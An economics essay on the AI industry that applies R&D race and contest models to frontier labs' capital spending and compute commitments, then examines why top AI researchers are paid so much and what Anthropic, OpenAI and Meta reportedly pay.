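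In both models, companies do more research than they would if they shared the profits. Suppose an invention is worth $100 billion to its owner, each year of delay costs $10 billion, and one company working alone would take two years on average. A second, identical company working separately would cut the average wait to one year, saving the two companies about $10 billion in total. But the second company gets an even chance of a $100 billion prize, so it would pay nearly $50 billion to take part. Most of what it hopes to win would otherwise have gone to the first company, and much of its work duplicates the first company's.

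The usual reply is that companies capture only part of the value of their research. Customers may gain far more from an invention than they pay for it, and competitors learn from it without paying. If each year of delay in the example also costs customers $60 billion, the second company's research is worth $70 billion to everyone combined, but the company still won't pay more than $50 billion for it. In that case there is too little research, even though the two companies duplicate each other's work. Copying makes the shortfall worse, as in Doraszelski's example of free imitation.

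This reply is strong in the case of AI, where distillation spreads what the leaders learn and customers benefit from lower prices. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, released only two months earlier. The leading companies may waste a lot of money on parallel attempts to build the same thing, and the world may still get more from their research than it costs. But if faster research also endangers people outside the companies, the case that they spend too much on it becomes stronger.

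In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races with several stages in which each company can see how far the other has got. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together. A company that is far behind would have to win several stages in a row against a leader that can respond to any burst of effort, so it does better to save its money. Once it gives up, the leader can reduce its effort too. Fudenberg and Koh place this result in a wider literature on laggards that become discouraged and laggards that leap past the leader. Companies also spend less in the all-pay auction when they value the prize unequally. If one of the two companies values the prize at $450 billion and the other still values it at $900 billion, their average combined spending falls from $900 billion to about $338 billion.

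If these models are right, AI spending should be high now, because the lead keeps changing, and should fall if one company pulls clearly ahead. The models are less good at explaining why companies that are behind show no sign of giving up. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and another $278 billion in 2027 in its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Perhaps its managers expect one good idea to let Grok overtake the leaders. But SpaceX can also make money without winning, since Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI division about $3.1 billion a month once Anthropic has all the capacity it ordered.

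### What AI companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to put between $720 billion and $740 billion into capital projects in 2026, mostly chips and data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, sets out how their plans changed over the year:

| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
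| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In July, Microsoft planned to spend $175 billion, and it lowered that figure only because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

Three of the four now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 and were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13 percent of its market value in a day even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Investors disliked the spending and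 were also worried about slow growth in search advertising.

Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so its spending appears mainly as commitments to pay later. Its prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. This cost is unrelated to the hypothetical $900 billion prize above. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Mint reports that Anthropic expects a further $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed dollar amount.

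These payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, well above Anthropic's current annualised revenue of $81 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company will need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup them. Mowshowitz quotes figures showing that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its stock market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums would cover about half of what it owes by the end of 2030.

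Adding Anthropic's commitments to the capital spending of the four large companies would count some data centres twice. When Google builds a data centre and rents it to Anthropic, the construction cost appears in Google's capital spending and the rent appears in Anthropic's commitments.

Tullock's formula can also be used to estimate the prize from spending. With three equal rivals, each spends two ninths of the prize, so if Anthropic's entire $900.9 billion were a bid to win, the prize would be about $4 trillion. That is certainly more than Anthropic expects, because much of the computing power will serve paying customers and the payments are spread over nearly twenty years.

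### Present demand or a race

The simplest alternative explanation for the spending is that customers want more AI than companies can supply. Chittum reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown 48 percent. Anthropic also says it is short of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware, and its revenue has so far grown faster than its computing bill.

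But most of Anthropic's computing power doesn't serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving them took at most 27 percent of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool, so if it really had customers waiting, it passed up a very profitable use of that power to do more research.

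Current demand alone can't explain that choice, but ordinary competition might. Anthropic needs new models to keep its customers, so research that earns nothing this quarter may protect next year's sales. The 27 percent figure therefore shows that Anthropic is investing heavily in its future rank, but not whether it is competing for a decisive prize or just the next round of customers.

Anthropic's contracts show how much of its spending depends on a sales forecast. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that at the end of June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of work that Anthropic had yet to deliver. Anthropic's own minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, were $265.6 billion, up from about $55 billion six months earlier. It has promised to pay suppliers about $25 for every dollar that customers have promised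 to pay it. This comparison understates future sales because most customers pay for what they use.

Dario Amodei discussed that forecast in December 2025. According to EconoTimes, he said that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will produce. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. That is much more cautious than Zuckerberg's willingness to risk a couple of hundred billion dollars, and more like a company preparing for demand than one staking everything on a single race. However, Anthropic made most of its commitments after he said this, so we can't be sure it still plans this way.

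Present demand explains Microsoft's spending fairly well and Amazon's less well. Amazon put $75.8 billion into capital projects in the third quarter, while its whole cloud business took in $46 billion, although it also builds warehouses. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so demand from cloud customers can't explain most of its planned spending. SpaceX plans to spend more than seven times as much in 2027 as the roughly $37 billion a year that Anthropic will pay it. Some of this spending is surely a bet on future sales, but Zuckerberg's remarks make a race the more natural explanation for Meta's.

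Better data on what companies cut when sales slow could help distinguish the two explanations. Companies building for customers should cut research and new capacity together, while companies that are racing should protect research and cut other things first. The third quarter of 2026 provides weak evidence of racing, because Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, yet Tom's Hardware counts about $245 billion of new minimum commitments since the end of June, including leases. But a company growing 47 percent in three months needs more capacity anyway, and contracts of that size take a long time to negotiate.

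It would help more to know how each company divides its computing power between customers and research each quarter, and how much sits idle, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. It would also help to see how companies respond to news about the prize. If one developer showed that its AI could run most of its research, nobody's current sales would change that week, so a sudden rise in rivals' research budgets would be hard to explain by present demand.

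Anthropic can start giving notice on its SpaceXAI contract in 2027. If its sales have stalled by then and it keeps paying $3.1 billion a month so that its researchers can use the chips, that will be good evidence of a race. A decision to leave would be harder to interpret, because cheaper capacity from Broadcom will be arriving at about the same time.

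## How the prize turns into pay for researchers

A company that would spend billions on computing power for a slightly better chance of winning can value researchers the same way. If winning is worth $1 trillion more than losing, a researcher who raises the chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points (one in 10,000) is worth $100 million. That value depends on the prize as much as on the researcher, so a company that expects to gain only $100 billion from winning should value the same researcher at $10 million.

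These figures are the most a company should pay, and an employer with no competitors for its staff could pay far less. Economists have three main explanations of why pay at the top can get so high. In a tournament, an employer pays a large salary at the top because the prospect of it makes everyone below work harder. The superstar effect means that small differences in ability produce large differences in pay because the best person's work reaches a very large market. In a bidding war, employers push up one another's offers, and each may pay extra to keep a person away from a rival. The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions:

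| Explanation | Who should earn most | What should reduce top pay |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Whoever wins promotion, even if the runner-up is just as able | A cheap way to measure and reward each person's output |
| Superstar effect | People whose work reaches the most users | A smaller market, or an easy way to replace one excellent person with several good ones |
| Bidding war | People whom several rivals want | Fewer bidders |

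### Pay as a prize for promotion

Suppose a company raises its research director's pay by $10 million, and 200 researchers who hope to get the job each do an extra $60,000 worth of work. The company gains $12 million in output, even if the director does nothing differently.

In Lazear and Rosen's model, the contestants in effect fund the prize themselves. If two researchers each expect to produce work worth $2 million, the winner might get $3 million and the loser $1 million. Each stakes $1 million of pay, and the winner takes both stakes. If frontier developers worked this way, many of their junior researchers would earn less than their work was worth. Outsiders can't check that, but people who commonly earn around $1 million a year don't seem to be giving up pay for a chance at a prize.

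Contestants also have to know about a prize before it can make them work harder. The researchers Meta approached in 2025 had mostly built their reputations before anyone expected offers of that size. Tournament theory therefore does little to explain the first offers, although those offers may well motivate researchers who now hope to receive one.

An employer may give a large raise on promotion only to keep the person from leaving, and not to motivate juniors. Rival companies take a promotion as a sign that the people who know someone's work best think highly of it, so they become willing to offer that person more, and the employer has to raise the person's pay to keep them. DeVaro and Fung (2024), in *The Importance of Luck in Executive Promotion Tournaments*, found a way to tell the two causes apart. When luck plays a larger part in promotion, an employer who uses the raise to motivate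 juniors has to widen the pay gap to get the same effort, whereas a gap caused by rival offers shrinks, because rivals learn less about ability from a promotion and offer less.

DeVaro and Fung tested this on executives' base salaries. Among the nearly 85 percent of firms in the middle of the size range, pay gaps were smaller where luck played a larger role, as expected if rival firms' bids set the pay. The smallest 13 percent of firms and the largest 2.5 percent, with assets above $112 billion, looked more like designed tournaments.

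Google, Meta and Microsoft are all in that largest group. DeVaro and Fung suggest that very large firms can run tournaments because their executives have few bigger firms to move to. But a leading AI researcher can choose among several enormous employers. DeVaro and Fung also found stronger signs of bidding in highly concentrated industries, and AI resembles one. Bidding therefore probably explains more of top researchers' pay than a designed tournament does, though nobody has run this test on researchers.

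### A small edge in a very large market

Sherwin Rosen published his theory of superstars in 1981, the same year as his tournament paper with Lazear. To illustrate it, suppose one researcher's ideas would raise a company's revenue by 0.10 percent and the next-best candidate's by 0.09 percent. At Anthropic, which currently has revenue of $81 billion a year, the difference is worth $8.1 million a year. At a start-up with revenue of $81 million, it is worth $8,100. If the next-best candidate would take the job for $1 million, Anthropic could afford to pay the better one up to $9.1 million, about nine times as much for an 11 percent larger contribution. It would have to pay that much only if another company with a similar market wanted the same person.

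Anson Ho applied the theory to AI in a May 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He gives two conditions for the superstar effect: one person's work can reach a big market, and employers can't easily replace quality with quantity. American labour statistics fit the first condition. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times the median for truck drivers. Ho argues that AI researchers have enormous reach because the same few models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users.

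The condition about quantity matters more for researchers than for singers. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that Rosen's original model works without it. In that model, talented people earn so much because they produce and sell more, as a singer does with a recording that millions buy. Perri adds the assumption that lesser talents are imperfect substitutes for stars, which explains why pay for the same amount of work would also rise steeply with talent. Ho's argument needs that assumption because a salaried researcher sells one working week like everyone else.

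Mark Zuckerberg's public reasons for Meta's hiring closely match Ho's conditions. He told investors in July 2025 that Meta was building an "elite, talent-dense team" (Meta, 2025). He said that people were excited to join because Meta could deliver leading models to billions of people (Fortune, 2025). According to The Stack, he also said that a frontier research team should be the smallest group that can "hold the whole thing in their head". However, even if he was paying partly to weaken a competitor, he would have been unlikely to tell investors so.

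### Judgement and failed experiments

Ho argues that an AI company can't make up for less capable researchers by hiring more of them, because computing power limits the number of experiments. In his example, a company can run ten large experiments. An outstanding researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all end up with the same two insights.

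The value of that extra insight depends on what an experiment costs. Suppose each one costs $50 million. A researcher who gets two useful results from every ten experiments needs fifteen to get three, at a cost of $750 million. The outstanding researcher needs only ten, which cost $500 million, saving the company $250 million. If an experiment cost $5,000, the saving would be only $25,000, and the company would do better to run more experiments than to pay millions for better judgement.

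A researcher's judgement can be very valuable even without a prize for being first. Anthropic kept at least $5.93 billion of computing power for its own work in the first half of 2026, so a researcher whose judgement saved 2 percent of it would have been worth about $119 million. Headhunters make a similar calculation in a November 2026 commentary on Huxiu. They say training a frontier model often costs over $100 million, so an expert who improves the training method can save a very large sum. The commentator concludes that the extra pay goes to whichever skill is scarcest at the time, and that a person can lose it without changing jobs or getting worse at the work.

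Ho adds that good judgement is worth less when many people have it. He cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search a shared pool of ideas. If each researcher independently finds half of the ideas that remain, the first finds 50 out of 100, the second 25 and the third 12 or 13. A company that already has many outstanding researchers would gain very little from another. Ho notes that this may overstate the problem, because colleagues can agree to look in different places.

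Someone who comes from a rival also knows what has already failed there. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) explains why companies hide such knowledge. In its model, two companies work on a risky project that will either pay well or prove to be a dead end, and either can switch to a safer but less valuable project. A company that reaches the dead end keeps quiet and switches to the safer project, where it has no competition while its rival wastes time on the failed one. This silence can also lead a company that has seen no success from its rival to suspect a hidden failure and abandon a project that would have worked.

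Hiring a researcher from a rival can keep a company from repeating the rival's failed experiments. If the rival has tried ten ideas and eight have failed, a company that would otherwise have tested all ten at $50 million each can save $400 million by skipping those eight. However, confidentiality agreements limit what the researcher may reveal, and results may not carry over to a different model. Ho counts such trade secrets as a separate cause of high pay. The first researcher hired from a team should be worth the most for this purpose, since later hires bring much of the same knowledge.

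### Taking a researcher from a rival

Under Tullock's formula, a company's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Suppose three companies each have 1,000 units of research effort, and a researcher adds one unit. If a company hires that researcher from a university, it has 1,001 units out of 3,001, and its chance rises by 0.022 percentage points. If it hires the researcher from a rival, it has 1,001 units out of 3,000, and its chance rises by 0.033 points, 1.5 times as much.

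The calculation is similar for any number of equal companies. Let N be the number of companies, x the effort of each and d the small amount that one researcher adds. A hire from outside raises the company's chance by

d(N − 1)/(N²x).

If the person comes from a rival, the rival's loss adds another d/(N²x), for a total of d/(Nx). Poaching therefore raises the company's odds N/(N − 1) times as much as hiring the same person from outside. This ratio is 2 with two companies, 1.5 with three and about 1.1 with ten. If a researcher is worth $100 million as a hire from a university, a company with one rival should pay up to $200 million to hire the same person from that rival.

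With only two companies, half of that $200 million comes from weakening the rival. A company could hire the rival's employee, give them nothing to do, and still gain as much as it would from an equally able outsider who worked hard.

When a researcher moves from one contestant to another, the total effort stays the same, so the old employer's chance of winning falls by exactly as much as the new employer's rises. Both should therefore be willing to pay the same amount, and their bidding can give the researcher nearly all of it. DeVaro and Fung note that in most models of this kind, the current employer matches outside offers and nobody leaves. In that case, the two companies have the same odds of winning as before and a much higher wage bill.

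The likelier a company is to win, the more it gains from depriving a rival of a researcher. A company with an 80 percent chance of winning gains five times as much from poaching a researcher as from hiring an equally good outsider, but a company with a 10 percent chance gains only 1.1 times as much. Meta was well behind the leaders when it made its offers in 2025. By this calculation, it stood to gain much more from the judgement and knowledge of OpenAI's staff than from the damage to OpenAI.

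Under some conditions, a company may even hire people whom it can't use well. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, model two rivals that can buy a start-up for its staff, although the start-up doesn't compete with either of them. Suppose each rival makes $100 million and the start-up makes $10 million. One rival could buy the start-up for $10 million, but it would use the staff poorly and make only $106 million before paying for them, which leaves it with $96 million. That looks like a bad purchase. But if there is an even chance that the other rival would buy the same people, use them very well and cut the first company's profit to $80 million, staying out is worth only $90 million on average. The first company buys the start-up, and the staff end up where they are less productive. (A company in that position could license a patent to its rival, but it doesn't own its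 employees.)

Benkert and colleagues find that this is most likely when there are few competitors, and especially when a dominant firm faces a challenger. It is less likely when companies bid at the same time. They think the argument could extend to direct hiring, but famous AI researchers can attract several offers at once, so it probably fits little-known start-up teams better.

Buying a start-up can also keep pay down. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2025) show in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* that an established company may buy a start-up to shut down its main competitor for specialised staff, who then have less bargaining power.

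A bidder may also want to raise its rivals' costs. SemiAnalysis (2025) said that Zuckerberg was "crushing the competitors by drastically increasing their cost per employee". Meta pays nothing when a researcher turns down its offer, but the researcher's employer may have to give raises to that person and to colleagues who compare their pay. If the employer raises the pay of 500 people by $500,000 a year each, the refused offer costs it $250 million a year.

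### Equity as a share of the prize

An employee with equity owns part of whatever the company wins. A stake of 0.01 percent in a company that becomes worth $1 trillion is worth $100 million, if later share issues don't dilute it. The company can offer such a stake without having the cash, and a recruit who believes in the prize may value it more than an outside investor would.

Equity gives each employee only a weak reason to work harder. Suppose a researcher with a 0.01 percent stake raises the company's odds of winning $1 trillion by 0.01 percentage points. The company's expected value rises by $100 million, but the researcher's share of that is $10,000.

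Equity has a much stronger effect on what employees want the whole company to do. If a three-month delay would lower the company's odds of winning by one percentage point, it would cost the company $10 billion and the researcher $1 million. Thousands of employees might have similar reasons to want an early release, including those who decide whether the model is ready. Equity can also favour caution. If three more months of testing would remove a 2 percent chance of an accident that would wipe out a $1 trillion company, the delay would save shareholders $20 billion on average, more than the $10 billion it would cost them. But shareholders gain nothing from preventing harm to other people unless that harm would also cost the company money.

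According to the Huxiu commentary, salaries arrive every month, whereas shares in a private company turn into cash only when an outsider offers to buy them. Employees who hope to sell therefore have a reason to want another impressive model before the next sale. Anthropic's employees were reluctant to sell when they had the chance in April 2026, which suggests that many expected the price to rise. Once a company lists its shares, employees who are free to sell can spread their wealth across other investments and so have less to lose if their employer falls behind.

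Equity can also fail to pay even when the work proves valuable. Google paid Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, $2.7 billion to license its technology and hired its two founders. According to the same commentary, the money in such deals goes to preferred investors first, and the employees who stay may receive little for their options. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Researchers who have seen this happen have good reason to ask for more cash or to negotiate personally with the larger company.

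### Wide pay gaps and cooperation

In Frank and Cook's widget factory, with the luck assumed earlier, each extra widget is worth $9.90 to the worker who makes it because it improves the odds of winning. The worker would gain just as much if the rival made one widget fewer, and would lose $9.90 by helping the rival make one more. A wider prize gap therefore increases the reward for both effort and sabotage.

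Personnel managers often defend narrow pay differences as a way to prevent conflict. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, found this far from obvious, since the best workers may resent narrow differences. But he showed that when pay depends on comparisons between colleagues, narrower gaps reduce uncooperative behaviour. Some narrowing is efficient among workers who are compared with one another, even though it also weakens their incentive to work hard.

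The laboratory tournaments in *Sabotage in Tournaments* support this mechanism. Participants worked harder and sabotaged one another more when the pay gap was wider. They sabotaged less when the experimenters called it "sabotage", and when those playing employers and workers talked and agreed on more equal prizes and higher output.

Researchers at an AI company can easily keep a promising result to themselves, be slow to explain their code, or find fault with a proposal that competes with theirs for chips. This is less visible than wrecking a colleague's training run, which they are unlikely to do. Such behaviour does more harm when each person's work depends on everyone else's, so very unequal pay can do the most damage at the companies that most need cooperation.

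Dario Amodei made a similar argument about Meta's offers. Fortune (2025) reports him saying that if Zuckerberg throws a dart and hits your name, you don't deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague. He said the offers could really hurt a company only if it panicked and destroyed its own culture by treating people unfairly. According to Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*, Anthropic ties pay to an employee's level and refused to match individual offers. Amodei said Meta had hired fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, despite trying. He had an interest in saying so, and the rising value of Anthropic's shares gave employees another reason to stay.

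### How much high pay reveals about ability

All these calculations depend on knowing what one researcher contributed, which is hard to measure because teams build large models. Suppose three people develop a training method worth $300 million, and it would fail if any one of them left. Each departure would cost the company $300 million, but the company can't pay all three that much. A rival that hired only one of them might get very little, which is a reason to hire a whole team at once. Ho also notes that many of the best-known researchers manage others, so part of their pay reflects what they help other people achieve.

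No company can observe a change of 0.01 percentage points in its odds of winning a race that happens only once. Bids therefore depend on guesses, and the company with the most optimistic guess tends to win. Suppose a researcher is worth $100 million, and five companies make independent estimates that are equally likely to fall anywhere between $50 million and $150 million. If each company bids up to its own estimate, bidding stops at the second-highest estimate, which averages about $117 million. Sensible bidders would allow for this and bid less, but Ho accepts that AI companies may misjudge how much researcher quality matters. They may also overestimate the prize, which would make every offer too high.

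The Huxiu commentary quotes figures from People in AI, which tracks careers on LinkedIn, showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in twelve months and lost 785. The data are rough and don't show whether the people who came were better than those who left, but Meta's pay clearly did not secure lasting loyalty. Even so, overpaying researchers is a small mistake compared with the cost of chips. A researcher who made Meta's planned 2026 capital spending of $135 billion just 0.1 percent more productive would be worth $135 million. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, said Meta's offers were fairly cheap compared with the value that companies create.

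SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta's typical offer was 100 times what the recipients' peers earned. That is poor evidence that the recipients were 100 times as able, because a large market, knowledge of a rival's secrets or a second bidder can each turn a small edge into a large pay gap. Economists disagree about whether stars have to be more talented than everyone else. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, contrasts Rosen's view that they do with his own earlier work, in which one of several equally talented artists can become a star because audiences prefer an artist other people already know. Fame could have a similar effect in AI if a well-known researcher attracts investors and other recruits.

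Real differences in ability could still be large. Ho points out that good research may require several skills whose effects multiply. Someone who is 20 percent better at each of five such skills would be about 2.5 times as productive. Nobody has a good way to measure these differences. Existing tests, such as METR's RE-Bench, use short, isolated tasks, while real projects involve millions of lines of code and extensive coordination.

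The size of the ability gap also affects how much AI could speed up its own development. If top researchers were 100 times as good as average ones, an AI system that matched a top researcher would speed up research far more than one that matched an average researcher. Ho suspects that the true gap may be much smaller, though he doubts that people who expect very rapid progress rely much on this point.

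## What frontier AI companies pay

Reports about AI pay often compare figures that measure different things. Suppose a company hires an engineer on a salary of $400,000 and promises shares worth $4 million, a quarter of which vest (become the engineer's to keep) each year. A visa application would show $400,000. The company's accounts would add about $1 million a year in stock expense. A newspaper might report the four-year total of $5.6 million. If the share price then rose tenfold, another newspaper might report that the engineer had $40 million in stock. If the engineer turned the job down or left after six months, they would receive little or none of that money.

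Anthropic's prospectus has the most reliable figures, although they are totals for the whole company. OpenAI has published nothing comparable. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), but Yeni Şafak reports that the company plans to wait until 2027.

### Stock at Anthropic

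Anthropic's stock compensation expense was $1.2 billion in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. It was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Headcount grew about 170 percent in the last twelve months of that period, so Anthropic must have had roughly 1,960 employees in September 2025. Dividing the 2025 expense by that headcount gives about $610,000 per employee.

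That average is too low because it leaves out restricted stock units (RSUs), which are shares promised to employees on certain conditions. Most of Anthropic's RSUs require four years of service and a public listing of the company's shares. Anthropic had not recorded any expense for them by June 30, 2026, because it did not yet consider the listing probable. If it had listed that day, it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once and another $23.7 billion over an average of about 2.1 years. The $23.7 billion works out to roughly $11 billion a year, or $2.1 million for each of the 5,300 employees, on top of salaries, older stock options and any later grants.

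Companies generally base these expenses on what the shares were worth on the day of the grant, so a later rise in the share price doesn't increase them. The expenses are therefore a fairly good guide to what Anthropic thought it was paying.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* values 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion under RSUs at the listing price of $83, for a total of $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee. The article notes that this is only an average. It also differs from what employees actually owned. None of the RSUs had met their service condition when the company listed, so employees had yet to earn about $85 billion of the total. Former employees probably own some of the options too, though the calculation divides everything among current staff. It also leaves out the options' average exercise price of $2.91 per share, but subtracting that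 would lower the total by only about $5 billion.

An outdated headcount would distort the average much more. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees in August. With 2,500 employees, the average would be $93 million.

A few large holdings also pull the average far above what a typical employee has. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees hold more than $1 million in equity, 2,800 more than $10 million and nearly 600 more than $100 million. If so, the median employee has a little over $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity, according to The Business Times'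 *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The estimates may differ partly because Sacra leaves out unvested equity. Both firms rely on models, since the prospectus doesn't show how Anthropic divides equity among its staff.

### How a rising share price distorts pay

Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to close at $97.17 on their first day of trading. The rise added about $25 billion to the value of the options, or $4.7 million per employee, without any decision by Anthropic to raise pay.

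Over several years, a rising share price can make stock options far more valuable. In 2024, Anthropic granted options with an average exercise price (the price at which the holder can buy a share) of $1.30. Companies normally set the exercise price at about the current value of a share, so someone who received 100,000 of these options could have made little or nothing by exercising them immediately. At the listing price, they were worth $8.2 million. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options at $1.30, worth more than $1.1 billion before tax at the listing price.

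An employee's start date can therefore matter more to their pay than their seniority. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised an administrative job managing calendars and handling expense claims for $140,000 to $190,000 a year. The advertisement described equity as "a major component of the total compensation". Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told Reuters that early employees in very junior roles should do better than senior people who joined just before the listing. That difference has very little to do with how much Anthropic values each person's work.

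Employees have sold some of their shares. In 2025, people who had worked at Anthropic for at least two years could sell up to 20 percent of their shares back to the company, up to a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026, current and former staff and other selected shareholders sold nearly 180 million shares for $4.66 billion, or $25.91 a share, less than a third of the listing price seven months later. Since the listing, employees other than the founders have been able to sell 10 percent of their holdings, and they can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Mint reports that each of the seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing.

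Anthropic warns in the prospectus that employees who become wealthy may no longer need to work. Its large stock of unvested RSUs gives them a reason to stay, but $2 million a year matters less to someone who already has $10 million. Amodei has a related worry, that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep staff who are committed to the company's mission. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. (One candidate wrote anonymously that they would not be happy.)

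### Salaries and OpenAI's average

Salaries vary much less than stock holdings. Anthropic advertises base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, according to the Free Press Journal. American employers that sponsor a foreign worker's visa must also declare the actual wage, which an advertised range doesn't show. In declarations from 2025, Business Insider found an average base salary of $387,500 for 14 technical employees at Anthropic and about $292,000 for 29 at OpenAI. These records are reliable for the salaries they cover, but they leave out stock and everyone who doesn't need a visa.

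Employees also report their own pay on websites such as Levels.fyi. In November 2023, Bloomberg used data from the site to report that OpenAI engineers were earning about $800,000 a year, including stock. Self-reported figures cover more of a person's pay than visa records do, but they depend on which employees choose to report and how those employees value shares they can't yet sell.

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, on top of salary, according to Wall Street Journal calculations from financial documents, as reported by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Across roughly 4,000 employees, that implies a total of about $6 billion. The Journal also compared OpenAI with 18 other technology companies in the year before each went public. OpenAI's average was 34 times theirs and about seven times Google's in 2003.

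These comparisons probably exaggerate how unusual OpenAI is. Any of the 18 companies that used RSUs with a listing condition, as Anthropic did, would have recorded no expense for those RSUs before listing. OpenAI also pays contractors to supply cleaners and guards, so its average probably leaves out its lowest-paid workers. But only very large errors could account for the entire factor of 34.

Whether OpenAI pays more than Anthropic is less clear. OpenAI's $1.5 million is about two and a half times Anthropic's $610,000 for the same year, but Anthropic's figure leaves out the RSUs. Anthropic has yet to record $2.1 million a year for them, which suggests that the two companies' pay is now much closer, or that Anthropic's is higher.

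### Meta's offers

Meta's 2025 offers are the best-known figures in AI pay, but they are also among the least certain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even larger yearly pay. People at Meta replied that calling such offers typical was an exaggeration, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, said he had not received a $100 million signing bonus.

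Altman and Beyer could both be right. Meta might have offered such a bonus to other people, and Beyer's denial leaves the size of his whole package unknown. Both companies also had reasons to distort the truth slightly. Altman could make staff who left look greedy by describing large offers, and Meta didn't want to give its next recruit a number to ask for.

Wired reported that Meta had offered up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. Meta said that the press had misrepresented the size and structure of its packages. If the report was accurate, the largest offers averaged $75 million a year. That is about 50 times OpenAI's average stock compensation per employee, though it compares Meta's highest offers with an average.

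The evidence that Ruoming Pang accepted a very large offer is somewhat better. He led the team that built Apple's AI models, and Meta reportedly offered him more than $200 million over several years. That was well above the pay of any senior Apple executive except Tim Cook, the chief executive. Pang moved to Meta, and several of his colleagues followed. His move makes the report more believable, but it doesn't confirm the amount or how much of it he received.

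OpenAI responded with counter-offers and revised its pay. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. Some of OpenAI's $1.5 million average may therefore be the cost of keeping people Meta wanted, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

A reported offer can be far from the money someone receives, as Andrew Tulloch's case shows. Tulloch spent about a decade at Meta, then went to OpenAI and later helped found Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. According to the Wall Street Journal, Murati turned down Zuckerberg's proposal to buy the company, and Meta then approached more than a dozen of her employees. Tulloch declined a package that, the newspaper reported in August 2025, could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years if he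 earned top bonuses and Meta's shares did extraordinarily well.

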